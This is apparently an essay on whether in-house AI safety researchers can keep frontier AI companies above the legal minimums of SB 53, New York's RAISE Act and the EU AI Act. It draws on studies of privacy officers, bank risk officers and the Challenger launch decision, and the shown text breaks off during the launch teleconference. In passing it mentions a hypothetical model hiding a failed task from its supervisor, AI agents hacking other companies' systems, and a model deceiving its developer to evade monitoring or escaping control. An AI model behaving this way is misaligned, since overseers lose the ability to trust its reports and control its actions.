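# Can in-house safety researchers keep AI companies above the legal minimum?

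## Legal minimums for frontier AI and the case for relying on safety staff

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. They power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and software agents that can work for hours with little supervision. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. These companies also employ researchers to work out how the models could do serious harm. The first laws aimed at those harms have come into force in Europe and the United States since August 2025.

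None of these laws requires a company to get government approval before releasing a new model, so a company may lawfully release a model that its own safety staff think unready. OpenAI's response to safety concerns has varied. On September 28, 2026, it announced that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. A day later, the New York Times revealed that employees had earlier warned OpenAI's executives that the company supervised its model tests too loosely, and that the executives had set the warnings aside to avoid delaying releases. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes both events.

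An old worry about regulation is that companies will treat the legal minimum as the target. One reply, in the case of AI, is that these companies employ many people who know the dangers and will push for more than the law requires.

### Terms, and who the safety staff are

The legal floor is the least that binding law requires of a company. Minimum compliance means aiming for the legal floor and taking on no significant burden beyond it. A company that adds a few pages to a report it had to publish anyway is still at minimum compliance, because the extra pages are almost no burden. Above-floor practice is any safety measure a company takes that the law does not require. A counterweight is a group inside a company whose pressure changes decisions that commercial pressure would otherwise settle. A team that writes alarming memos is not a counterweight if the launch still goes ahead on the planned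 date.

Safety staff are employees whose job is to find, measure or reduce the dangers of the company's AI models. The work varies a good deal:

- Alignment researchers study whether a model does what its developers intend, including when it has a chance to cheat or to deceive them, and look for training methods that make it more trustworthy.
- Dangerous-capability testers try to find out what a model could do at its worst. They might check whether it can guide a novice toward a biological weapon, or break into a computer network unaided.
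- Misuse-safeguard teams build the defenses between a dangerous capability and the public, such as filters on what the model will answer and monitoring of suspicious accounts, and then try to break them.

A compliance officer starts from a written obligation and checks whether the company can show that it has met it, while safety staff start from the model and may well find a danger that no rule mentions. Suppose a model passes every test in the company's published policy, but an alignment researcher notices that it hid a failed task from the person supervising it. The compliance officer can finish the review, but the researcher probably wants to delay the release.

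California law comes close to defining safety staff. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), or SB 53, gives special whistleblower protection to any "employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". That is narrower than the definition used here, because most of the incidents the statute lists involve death, injury or damage to property. A researcher who studies milder failures might not qualify.

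Deciding how much risk is acceptable is a separate job. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) follows established standards in placing that decision at the planning stage, where an organization sets its criteria before anyone has identified or measured a particular danger. Safety staff may advise on the criteria without having the final say, so they can be right about the size of a risk and still not get to decide whether the company takes it. Outsiders can't simply look up the right criteria either, since Ziosi and colleagues found a notable lack of stable scientific consensus in the field. That is part of the reason legislators have mostly avoided writing numerical limits into law.

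### What the law requires as of December 2026

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning, and its heavier duties apply to "large" developers, with annual revenue above $500 million. The law addresses catastrophic risk, which the California Legislature defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from its developer's or user's control.

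A large developer must:

- write, publish and follow a safety framework, which is a policy on the dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them;
- publish a report before or at the release of each new model, with summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and how far third-party evaluators (outside organizations that test models or examine safety practices) took part;
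- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models, every three months unless it specifies another reasonable schedule;
- report critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days, and alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger;
- make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about how well it follows its framework.

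These rules require companies to write things down, report them to the state, tell the truth and follow their own policies. A company could publish an accurate report that its new model carries grave risks and release the model the same day without breaking any of these rules, as long as its own framework allowed the release. The legislators seem to have known this, since they wrote in their findings that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking due care. The statute also encourages, but does not require, disclosures that go beyond industry best practice.

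The thresholds also leave out a lot. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). If nobody is injured, such a hack seems to fall outside the duty to report critical safety incidents, unless the model also deceived its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk.

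The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and only California's Attorney General can sue for it. Amendments cut the maximum from $10 million, according to a California Legislature committee analysis. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for the law's heavier duties, takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the largest fine for one violation is less than a day of its revenue.

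Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of New York's equivalent in December 2025 and the final one on March 27, 2026, but the law does not take effect until January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* borrows most of SB 53, including the size thresholds and the duty to follow one's own framework. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives 15 days. It also bars a large developer from operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file, though the statement covers only names, addresses, major owners and contact details. Penalties run to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Those figures were ten times higher in the earlier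 version, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

The European Union's AI Act goes further than either state law. Since August 2, 2025, providers of the most advanced general-purpose models have had to assess and mitigate "systemic risks" from those models, and to notify the European Commission when they know they are developing one. The Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026 (European Commission, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*). It can now demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, order corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). In the most extreme cases, the Commission's AI Office can restrict a model's availability, withdraw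 it or recall it (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*), a power that neither state law contains.

The Commission published a code of practice in July 2025 that explains how to comply. Its safety chapter commits signatories to a "state-of-the-art" safety and security framework, according to the text reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Signing is optional, and a provider may show compliance in other ways, but the Commission reports that most of the relevant companies have signed. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, described the chapter as a minimum standard of practice.

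A duty to mitigate risk is stronger than a duty to describe how one approaches it. The AI Office could find a company's safeguards inadequate even if the company had fully followed its own framework. But the company does not need the office's consent before release, and the office would have to learn what the company's safety staff already knew.

### Frameworks that become law for the company that wrote them

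SB 53 requires a developer to follow its own framework, which must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous, the safeguards that follow, and the security of unreleased models. For each subject, the developer must describe how it "approaches" the matter. The statute sets no thresholds and names no safeguards, so the company decides on the ones it must follow. In practice, much of the drafting falls to safety staff, who have the technical knowledge to do it, and the argument about relying on them depends partly on this role.

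Suppose a company's testing team drafts a promise not to release any model able to give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon until outside testers have tried and failed to break the model's safeguards. Once executives approve the promise and the company publishes it, releasing a model in breach of it exposes the company to a penalty. A rival whose framework has no such promise can release an equally capable model, with the same weak safeguards, without breaking any rule. The two companies therefore have different legal minimums under the same statute, and the staff who drafted the promise helped set the higher one.

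Safety staff only partly set the legal minimum, because executives can refuse to include a commitment in the company's framework or remove it later. A developer that makes a material change to its framework has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but no official has to find the justification convincing. On a plain reading, the 30 days run from the change itself, so a company could loosen a commitment, release a model under the looser version, and publish its reasons weeks later.

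Making promises enforceable also changes which promises a company will want to make. Before 2026, a company could easily publish a firm commitment in a framework and faced little legal risk if it broke it. Now a precise commitment carries a legal risk that a vague one does not, since a promise to "consider" outside testing is hard to breach. Safety staff can now use commitments to bind their employer, but the employer's lawyers have a reason to read the draft closely. It is unclear from the statute which effect is larger.

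The boundary between the legal minimum and practice above it shifts for the same reason. An outside test that a company runs by choice is above the minimum, but once the company's framework promises the test, running it is only compliance. The frameworks themselves also went from voluntary to required. Both the California and New York legislatures recorded in their findings that the major developers had already adopted them voluntarily. That could count in favor of safety staff, if legislators copied their work into law. It also means that the central duty in both statutes required the leading companies to do something they were already doing.

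Europe's rules give a company less room to lower its own minimum, because the "state-of-the-art" standard is set outside the company and can't be met by publishing a justification. But the state of the art still depends heavily on what safety staff at the leading companies have built and gotten adopted.

### The White House accord and the bills in Congress

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, a dedicated oversight team, an independent external auditor, and a board committee to review the auditor's reports. They also said they would work to keep their tools from hacking or accessing systems in unintended ways.

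The accord is voluntary and does not change the legal minimum. Trump called it "morally binding", and according to its text it may "make sense to codify these steps" later, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. They also noted that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had already promised them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the accord only "a start", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. A company that wrote its auditor into its published framework would be legally bound in California to keep that promise, but by SB 53 rather than by the accord. A separate White House procedure for vetting models before release is also voluntary, and the government has kept its details secret, as Forlini (2026) reported in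 *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

Congress is considering several bills that would change the legal minimum. The main bipartisan bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would establish federal oversight of how frontier AI is developed and deployed. In October 2026 Anthropic circulated its own draft, under which registered outside evaluators would assess frontier models. The Commerce Department could ask a court to block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. The draft would also override SB 53, according to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), though Anthropic said after criticism that it would revise that part. On October 9, Hashim and Irwin wrote in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (2026) that none of the bills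 they surveyed would pass this year.

Many Democrats object to the FRONTIER Act too because it would override state laws. A federal statute could therefore weaken some legal requirements while strengthening others, and a company that behaved well only because of SB 53 might then stop. If safety staff are a real counterweight, the company should keep behaving well after the law changes.

### The argument

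Set out in steps, the case for relying on safety staff runs like this:

1. A company can obey the law and still take risks that its own experts find unacceptable.
2. Safety staff know those risks and want more than the law requires.
3. Safety staff have the authority or the bargaining power to change what the company does.
4. That power holds even when using it costs the company a release or a lead over its rivals.

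Therefore the legal floor will not become standard practice.

The statutes nearly settle premise 1. In the United States, it is true as the law is written, since SB 53 requires a company to make reports and follow a policy that it writes itself. In Europe, the premise is weaker, because a company whose own experts found a risk unacceptable would struggle to show that it had mitigated that risk, though it could still release the model and wait to see whether the AI Office objected.

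The other three premises are claims about people and companies, which no statute can establish. They also have to hold fairly widely, because "standard practice" describes an industry. One company with an unusually strong safety team would not be enough if its competitors released whatever the law allowed. Even if the argument fails, its conclusion could still be true, since lawsuits, nervous customers or public anger might keep companies above the legal minimum without any help from safety staff, but the argument is about whether the staff can be relied on to do it.

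Premise 2 would be false if most safety staff thought the legal minimum was sufficient, or if they saw too little of the company's work to know what risks it was taking. Premise 3 would be false if executives could override safety staff's objections whenever they liked without noticeable consequences. Premise 4 would be false if safety staff could get extra tests and longer reports but not changes that would postpone a launch or let a rival get ahead.

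## How privacy officers, environmental managers and risk officers have changed company practice

AI safety researchers are a new kind of employee, but companies have long paid people to worry about something other than sales. A chief privacy officer oversees how a company handles personal data. An environmental manager tries to cut what a factory puts into the air and water, and a bank's chief risk officer watches for loans and trades that could bankrupt it. Like safety staff, they work for the company whose behavior they are trying to improve. Studies of all three jobs bear on premise 2, that insiders want more than the law requires, and premise 3, that they have the power to get it.

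### Environmental managers

In *Greening the Firm*, Prakash (2000) looked inside companies to explain why they exceed environmental law, whereas explanations usually start with outside influences such as regulators, customers or the price of waste. He studied ten cases at two American health-care companies, Baxter International and Eli Lilly, where he interviewed managers and had access to meetings and documents. Both companies adopted some environmental policies that went beyond legal requirements and passed over others, which is hard to explain by outside pressure alone. Prakash traced the adoptions to managers, who in some cases had enough power to impose the policy on their colleagues and in others led them to cooperate.

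These ten cases show premise 3 holding on a small scale. They can't show how often it holds, because the sample is small and a company that lets a researcher into its meetings is probably more comfortable with its record than most. In *Why do firms adopt 'beyond-compliance' environmental policies?* (2001), Prakash called explanations based on outside pressure under-specified, meaning incomplete rather than wrong.

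Kagan, Gunningham and Thornton's *Explaining Corporate Environmental Performance* gives a better idea of how much managers add. It compared 14 pulp and paper mills in Australia, New Zealand, British Columbia and the states of Washington and Georgia. The mills made similar products under different regulators, so the comparison could separate the effect of the rules from other influences. In *Sources of Corporate Environmental Performance*, Thornton, Kagan and Gunningham reported that tighter rules and growing political pressure over 30 years brought large improvements at all kinds of mills and made them more alike. They also found that many mills went beyond what the law required. Pressure from neighbors and activists and the attitudes of mill managers accounted for much of the remaining difference between mills.

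So managers mattered, but regulators and politicians had already driven most of the change. With only 14 mills, it is also hard to separate the managers' influence from that of the neighbors, because a mill under close local scrutiny may well appoint greener managers.

The three researchers call this kind of local pressure a "social license", meaning the behavior that a community will tolerate from a business. *Social Licence and Environmental Protection* describes several ways it works. A company may fear for its reputation, and angry neighbors can also get regulators to enforce existing rules more strictly or write tougher conditions into a mill's permit. The same researchers later studied trucking and concluded that such pressure was not enough there (*When Social Norms and Pressures Are Not Enough*, 2009). This is probably because people can smell a pulp mill from miles away and know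 who owns it, but few could name the company whose truck just passed.

### Chief privacy officers

The most encouraging evidence for safety staff comes from privacy. *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*, Bamberger and Mulligan's study based on interviews with chief privacy officers, found that leading companies were doing a good deal more than American statutes required. The United States has long had separate privacy statutes for things like medical and credit records but no general law, and critics had expected companies' privacy practices to be weak as a result.

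Bamberger and Mulligan later extended the work to Europe. The whole project involved more than sixty interviews between 2008 and 2012, most of them with the people in charge of privacy at large companies (*Privacy in Europe*, 2013). They chose these people by asking academics, lawyers, regulators, advocates and journalists who the leaders in the field were.

The American officers described the law as a minimum to build on. Their companies also tried to meet customers' expectations about data, including where no statute applied. Many officers were in top management and could take privacy concerns to the board. They also had people throughout the business. One officer's company had twenty staff who worked only on privacy, and he directed another 300 who handled it within their own business units.

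Corporate privacy practice differed between Germany, France and Spain, even though all three countries had to follow the same European Union directive on data protection. The leading German companies looked much like the American ones, with senior officers and privacy staff spread through the business. Spanish companies mostly left privacy to a central legal team, French companies gave it uneven attention, and both concentrated on the registrations and forms that their regulators required.

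Privacy professionals working under the same directive had quite different ideas of what their job was, which is a problem for premise 2. In Spain especially, they saw the job as complying with the law. Being a privacy professional doesn't automatically make someone want more than the law requires, and being a safety researcher may not either. Safety researchers do have one advantage, because many of them probably chose the work out of worry about AI.

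Bamberger and Mulligan acknowledge the main limit of their method, which is that they looked for leaders and did not intend the answers to describe companies in general. The officers were also describing their own programs. The study measured success by rank, staffing and procedures, and the interviews could not show whether customers' data was any safer.

### Why two studies of the same profession disagree

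*Designing Without Privacy* (Waldman, 2018) gives examples of popular apps that seemed to ignore privacy, which raises doubts about how much influence privacy officers had. Snapchat advertised photos that vanished after a few seconds, but recipients had several ways to keep them. The first version of Pokémon Go gained full access to the Google accounts of players who used them to sign in.

Over 16 months in 2016 and 2017, Waldman, a law professor and sociologist, interviewed nearly 80 technologists who design such products. He based the article on his interviews with those who had experience at high-tech companies. He also interviewed 14 lawyers at outside firms that advise on privacy.

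Many of the technologists Waldman interviewed thought privacy meant telling users what would happen to their data, or simply encrypting it. Few engineers remembered meeting one-on-one with a privacy professional to discuss their work. Eleven interviewees recalled some discussion of privacy, but only when they joined the company, and for one of them it was a five-minute video. A former start-up programmer said privacy was one of a thousand tasks and wasn't essential to success, "so it didn't get done". Google had created a privacy team in 2010, but several former employees said it worked almost entirely on security and had little to do with product design.

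Waldman thinks the officers' ideas had not yet reached the people who build products, and he does not say that Bamberger and Mulligan were wrong. If he is right, the two sets of interviews are consistent, because an officer can have a senior position and an excellent written policy while an engineer at the same company has never heard of either.

Some of the disagreement must also come from whom they asked. Bamberger and Mulligan looked for the best large companies, while Waldman's sample ran from Google and Facebook to start-ups where nobody was responsible for privacy. He found about a third of his interviewees through referrals from earlier ones, and he warns that the group does not represent all designers. Privacy officers also have every reason to describe their programs as successes, and engineers may never learn about an intrusive feature that a privacy officer stopped before anyone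 asked for a design.

The gap may be smaller for safety staff, because many of them are engineers who work directly on the model. But some of it would remain, because even after a safety team persuades executives to require a test, it still needs the people who train and deploy the model to run the test properly when they are behind schedule.

### Symbolic compliance

The two sides agree that detailed procedural rules encourage box-ticking, but they disagree about the effects of vague law. Bamberger and Mulligan think vagueness made privacy officers more powerful, because executives could not look up the answer and had to defer to an expert. Waldman (2020), in *Privacy Law's False Promise*, thinks vagueness lets companies decide what the law means, and that they usually decide in their own favor.

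His argument builds on the work of Lauren Edelman, a sociologist who studied how employers responded to civil rights law. In *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance*, she examined the personnel practices of 52 organizations with event-history analysis, a statistical method for finding what makes an organization adopt a practice sooner or later. She found that the civil rights mandates of the 1960s made arbitrary treatment of employees look illegitimate, and that formal protections for employees spread as a result. Employers did change their practices, but the adoption dates don't show whether an employee with a complaint got a fairer hearing.

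Her next step was to ask who decided what the law required. The Civil Rights Act banned discrimination without clearly defining it, so organizations had to work out the meaning for themselves and measure their own compliance, according to a summary of her 1992 article by the podcast Talking About Organizations, in *Organizations and Law*. Edelman eventually called the process legal endogeneity, which means that the organizations under a law end up supplying its content. As Waldman applies it to privacy, it goes roughly like this:

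1. Legislators pass a law that is vague, or that mainly requires procedures.
2. Professionals inside the company interpret the law, and treat it as a risk of lawsuits and investigations for the company to reduce.
3. The company adopts visible signs of compliance, such as training sessions, audits, checklists and written policies.
4. People inside the company come to see those signs as compliance itself.
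5. Judges and regulators accept the signs as evidence that the company obeyed the law, or legislators write them into new statutes.

The result is symbolic compliance, where the company has everything a well-run program would have except the outcomes. This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith, as the professionals who designed the training and checklists may have wanted them to work.

In *Industry Unbound* (2021), Waldman takes the argument further. His research took about four years and included 125 interviews and visits to product design meetings, according to a review in Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship. His publisher's summary of the book's introduction describes company bureaucracies that steer privacy workers toward "corporate-friendly approaches to privacy", so that their good intentions make little difference.

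If Waldman is right, in-house experts can do harm as well as fail to improve practice, because a privacy team whose paperwork satisfies the regulator can make poor practice safer for the company. Waldman can show how companies channel the work of privacy staff, but his case is weakened because he can't observe the same companies without any privacy staff. Without them, the companies might well have treated customers' data even worse.

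Frontier AI law fits the five steps uncomfortably well. SB 53 mainly requires procedures. The central one is the safety framework, which was a company practice before legislators wrote it into law, as in the last of the five steps. A framework is more than symbolic if it ever changes what a company releases or when.

### Do strong staff make companies careful, or do careful companies hire strong staff?

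The best statistical evidence that insiders matter comes from banking. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2010) uses hand-collected data on the 74 largest listed American bank holding companies to build an index of how strong and independent their risk management was. The index includes measures such as whether the chief risk officer was a senior executive and how that officer's pay compared with the chief executive's.

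In the 2012 version of the study, Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with a higher score before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and better returns during it. They also had lower tail risk, meaning less exposure to rare but very large losses. This link between score and tail risk held over the longer period from 1995 to 2010 as well.

Banks with senior risk officers may have smaller losses because their boards are cautious, whether or not the officers have any effect. Suppose that five banks have cautious boards and five have reckless ones. The cautious boards appoint senior, well-paid risk officers, and they also turn down dangerous loans. A researcher who compares the ten banks will find smaller losses where the risk officer is senior, even if no risk officer ever changed a decision. This is reverse causation in the broad sense that the company's caution produces the strong staff,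 and it affects every study in this area.

Ellul and Yerramilli tried to rule out other explanations for their result. In the 2010 version, they used bank fixed effects, which essentially compare each bank with itself in other years. If a bank takes fewer risks after it strengthens its risk function, its permanent character can't be the reason, because that didn't change. They also allowed for the possibility that a bank's past risk had influenced how it organized its controls. The result held in both checks.

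The checks can't rule out that a bank became more cautious for other reasons at the same time as it changed its staff. A new chief executive might promote the risk officer in January and cut risky lending in March, and the officer would appear to have caused the cut. The bias can also run the other way. A bank with a risky business needs a powerful risk officer more, so a simple comparison might make good officers look ineffective.

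The same difficulty is greater in research on internal reporting systems, the hotlines and websites that employees use to report theft, harassment or accounting fraud. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analyzed nearly two million reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies. Companies whose employees used the system more had fewer problems later. According to NAVEX's *Research: Whistleblowers Are a Sign of Healthy Companies*, an increase of one standard deviation in use, a fairly ordinary difference between companies, was associated with 6.9% fewer lawsuits and 20.4% lower settlements over three years.

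NAVEX sells internal reporting systems and supplied the data, as Ethical Systems noted in *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*, so the figures cover only the customers of one vendor with a commercial interest in the result. Fewer lawsuits might also mean that companies settled complaints quietly before they reached court. More importantly, *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018) interprets a large number of reports as a sign that management was trying to get ahead of problems. On that reading, employees' warnings are useful because managers already want to hear them, and a company whose managers don't could have the same hotline without benefiting from it.

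German law comes close to a cleaner test, in which companies that don't want a strong insider have to appoint one anyway. It requires companies above a certain size to have a data protection officer, and it protects the officer's job, independence and access to the board. Bamberger and Mulligan found that this requirement alone gave the office some influence in many companies, though far from all. The officers gained their full authority only later, after data breaches, penalties and bad publicity, while the statute that created their position stayed the same. So a legal mandate seems to give officers some of their influence even at companies that would not have appointed one voluntarily, and the rest depends on conditions outside the office.

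An AI company with cautious founders would hire many safety researchers and test its models thoroughly, so any comparison of AI companies under the same law has to account for the founders' caution. Reverse causation of this kind matters most when leadership or circumstances change. If the caution came from the founders, the researchers may not be able to preserve it once a new chief executive or a close race with a rival changes the company's priorities.

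### When insiders have succeeded

Insiders have done best where the law was vague but someone outside the company was ready to enforce it. The Federal Trade Commission, the main American consumer protection agency, polices privacy largely through a broad ban on "unfair or deceptive" practices. Executives couldn't be sure what would satisfy it, so they turned to their privacy officers. One officer recalled being asked for "a wonderful privacy program" and left to explain what that would be. Waldman, who is generally much more pessimistic, also found that companies were better at building privacy into their products after a regulator had intervened strongly.

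Without an enforcer, vague law probably leads to the symbolic compliance that Edelman described. American AI law is vague and has no penalty that would worry a large company. Europe's turnover-based fines come closer to a credible threat, but the power to impose them is only a few months old.

Public attention has often changed company practice where fines did not. By the time Bamberger and Mulligan wrote, 45 American states required companies to tell people when their data had leaked. Those laws turned lapses that nobody would have noticed into news stories, and privacy officers could then point to a rival's breach when they asked for money or staff. Under SB 53, reports of critical safety incidents go to a state office rather than to the public, so safety researchers may have fewer public incidents to point to. AI companies are well known, though, and in that respect they are more like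 the pulp mills than the truckers.

High rank is useful partly because it lets an insider join a project early. Bamberger and Mulligan cite Nigel Waters, a specialist in privacy impact assessments, who observed that experts who review a project late tend not to advise starting again, even when that is obviously right. By then the company has settled the main design and spent much of the money, so it will rarely welcome such advice. This is why the leading officers put trained staff inside the business units, where they could raise a problem while it was still cheap to fix. A safety team that first sees a model a few weeks before launch is in the same position as the late reviewer. It can probably get a better filter or a longer report, but it will have a hard time getting the company to retrain the model.

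Finally, officers have found it much easier to change company practice when the measure also makes money, or at least doesn't help a competitor. The American privacy officers could tell their bosses that privacy earned customers' trust. They also shared their methods freely with officers at other companies, and one explained that privacy was worth more to an industry as a whole than to any single firm in it. Some AI safety work also makes models easier to sell, because customers want reliable models that follow instructions and resist hackers.

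Holding back a finished model is different, because the company alone bears the loss while its rivals benefit. The privacy studies give little reason to think that insiders can win that kind of argument through expertise. One American privacy officer, from a group chosen for its influence, told Bamberger and Mulligan that a request for $500,000 to research how customers give consent would fail, because hardly anyone outside the privacy team understood the subject. Delaying a frontier model would usually cost a company far more than $500,000.

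## Challenger: engineers who objected and were overruled

Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* recounts that the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on January 28, 1986. All seven people aboard died. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, had recommended against launching in the cold. Their managers backed them at first but changed their position after NASA objected.

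The engineers were rocket designers rather than dedicated safety staff, but they asked for an expensive delay on incomplete evidence, as safety staff at an AI company might have to. The case therefore bears on premise 3, that insiders have the power to change a decision, and premise 4, that they still have that power when using it is costly. It is also unusually well documented, because the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) questioned people on both sides of the argument and published their testimony in 1986.

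### What the O-rings did, and why cold mattered

Each booster was a stack of steel segments filled with solid fuel. Two rubber O-rings ran around each joint between segments to keep burning gas inside. The primary ring sat nearer the fuel, and the secondary ring was its backup.

The rings had to seal almost instantly. At ignition, pressure inside the booster bent the metal and widened the gap, so the rubber had to spring outward to keep it closed. Thiokol expected the secondary ring to seal if needed within the first 0.17 seconds. It was less likely to seal between 0.17 and 0.33 seconds, and unlikely to after that. If the primary ring moved too slowly and failed to seal, it could therefore be too late for the secondary ring to work.

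Cold rubber springs back slowly. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, compared sealing a joint with it to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. In a 1985 bench test, Thiokol squeezed a ring between two plates, then pulled the plates apart at roughly the speed a real joint opens. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, about 14 times the 0.17-second window. At 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. Seals in real boosters did better, probably because gas pressure helped push the ring into place.

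After a flight, inspectors looked for erosion, where hot gas had burned away part of a ring, and blow-by, where gas had got past a ring before it sealed. Blow-by was more worrying because an unsealed ring erodes much faster and the gas can reach the backup ring. The Rogers Commission found that on Challenger, the seals failed in the joint between the two lower segments of the right booster.

### How NASA and Thiokol came to accept the damage

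The first objections came from NASA's own engineers. Thiokol had predicted that the joint would close under pressure, but a 1977 test showed it opening. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters, called leaving the design unchanged unacceptable. He wrote two more memos, which his branch chief signed and sent up in January 1978 and January 1979. The Rogers Commission found no reply to either.

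After the shuttle began flying, rings started coming back damaged. The designers had expected no hot gas to reach the rings.

| Flight | What inspectors found | What NASA and Thiokol did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eroded 0.053 inches of a primary ring | Nobody raised it at the readiness review for the next flight |
| February 1984 | Erosion in two joints | They calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, and relied on a laboratory test in which a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed |
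| January 1985 | With the rings at 53°F, gas got past primary rings in two of the joints between segments | Thiokol said that cold made blow-by more likely, and accepted the risk; the one-page summary for NASA headquarters left temperature out |
| April 1985 | A primary ring in a nozzle joint never sealed and lost 0.171 inches | NASA's booster manager imposed a "launch constraint", then waived it for every later flight |

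The safety margin in 1984 was 0.005 inches, or about 5%. The erosion in April 1985 was nearly twice the calculated maximum. Engineers explained that the maximum applied only to a ring that had sealed, and this one hadn't. They blamed the leak check, in which technicians pumped air between the two rings before a flight to see whether they held. At low pressure, the putty on the inside of the joint could hold the air in and hide a bad seal.

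Raising the pressure solved that problem but made erosion of the rings worse. The air blew holes in the putty, and hot gas then shot through the holes onto the rings. The air also pushed the primary ring toward the wrong side of its groove, where a committee of the U.S. House of Representatives thought Challenger's ring had probably been sitting. Thiokol and NASA knew that higher pressure could increase erosion and chose it anyway, to be sure of catching bad seals. The choice was defensible, but it gave everyone a reason to expect damage that had nothing to do with cold.

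In December 1982 Marshall stopped counting the secondary ring as a backup, because it might not seal once the joint had opened, and reclassified the joint as one whose failure could destroy the shuttle. Three months later NASA headquarters waived its own redundancy requirement for the joint. Managers at both organizations kept citing the secondary ring as a reason to fly.

Diane Vaughan, a sociologist who studied the decision for years, called this pattern the normalization of deviance, meaning that a group gradually comes to accept warning signs as normal because nothing has gone wrong yet. Richard Feynman, the physicist on the Commission, compared it to Russian roulette because each safe return became a reason to accept the same damage on the next flight.

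### Boisjoly's memo

On July 31, 1985, Boisjoly wrote to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering. He said that if a joint between segments failed as the nozzle joint had in April, it would be a "jump ball" whether the backup held, and the likely result was loss of life. He asked for a team dedicated to the problem. A manager at Thiokol countersigned the memo, which the Online Ethics Center reproduces.

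He got one, at least on paper, when Lund announced a task force on August 20. The day before, Thiokol and Marshall managers had briefed NASA headquarters on the full history of seal damage. They recommended faster work on a fix and concluded that the shuttle was safe to fly in the meantime, as long as each joint passed a high-pressure leak check. According to Robison, Hoeker and Young (2002), who wrote their account with Boisjoly, waiting for a new design would have meant a two-year delay.

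On October 1 Robert Ebeling, who managed the motor's ignition system, began a report with the word "HELP!" and complained that only eight to ten engineers were really committed to the team's work. He believed that Thiokol should stop shipping motors until it fixed the seals. He told colleagues on the task force but, he later testified, not the right people.

In December, Thiokol asked Marshall to close the erosion problem in NASA's tracking system, although the fix was unfinished. Brian Russell, the engineer who had drafted the request, told the Commission he did it because someone had asked him to. A Marshall official wanted old problems off the list.

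The engineers had warned of the danger for six months and had obtained a task force, a briefing and some tests, but none of these postponed a flight. This counts against premise 4 even before we consider the launch decision itself.

### The night of January 27

Launch approval passed through four levels. Thiokol had to certify in writing that its boosters were ready, and Joe Kilminster, its vice president for the booster program, signed for the company. Above him were two managers at Marshall, Lawrence Mulloy, who was responsible for the boosters, and his superior, Stanley Reinartz. Above them, Arnold Aldrich ran the shuttle program from Houston, and Jesse Moore at NASA headquarters was at the top. Engineers could advise at every level but had no formal authority.

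The warning traveled as follows, in Florida time:

1. In the afternoon, Ebeling heard that temperatures might drop to 18°F overnight and called the seal engineers together. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, told him to involve Lund, so that this would be an engineering decision and not a program management one.
2. At 5:45 p.m., Thiokol told Marshall of its concern and suggested waiting until noon or the afternoon. Reinartz's deputy advised bringing in Aldrich. Reinartz decided not to.
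3. At 8:45 p.m., a second and larger teleconference began. The engineers went through their charts, and Lund recommended not launching with the rings below 53°F, the coldest temperature of any previous flight. Mulloy asked Kilminster for his recommendation, and Kilminster said he couldn't recommend launching against his engineers' advice.
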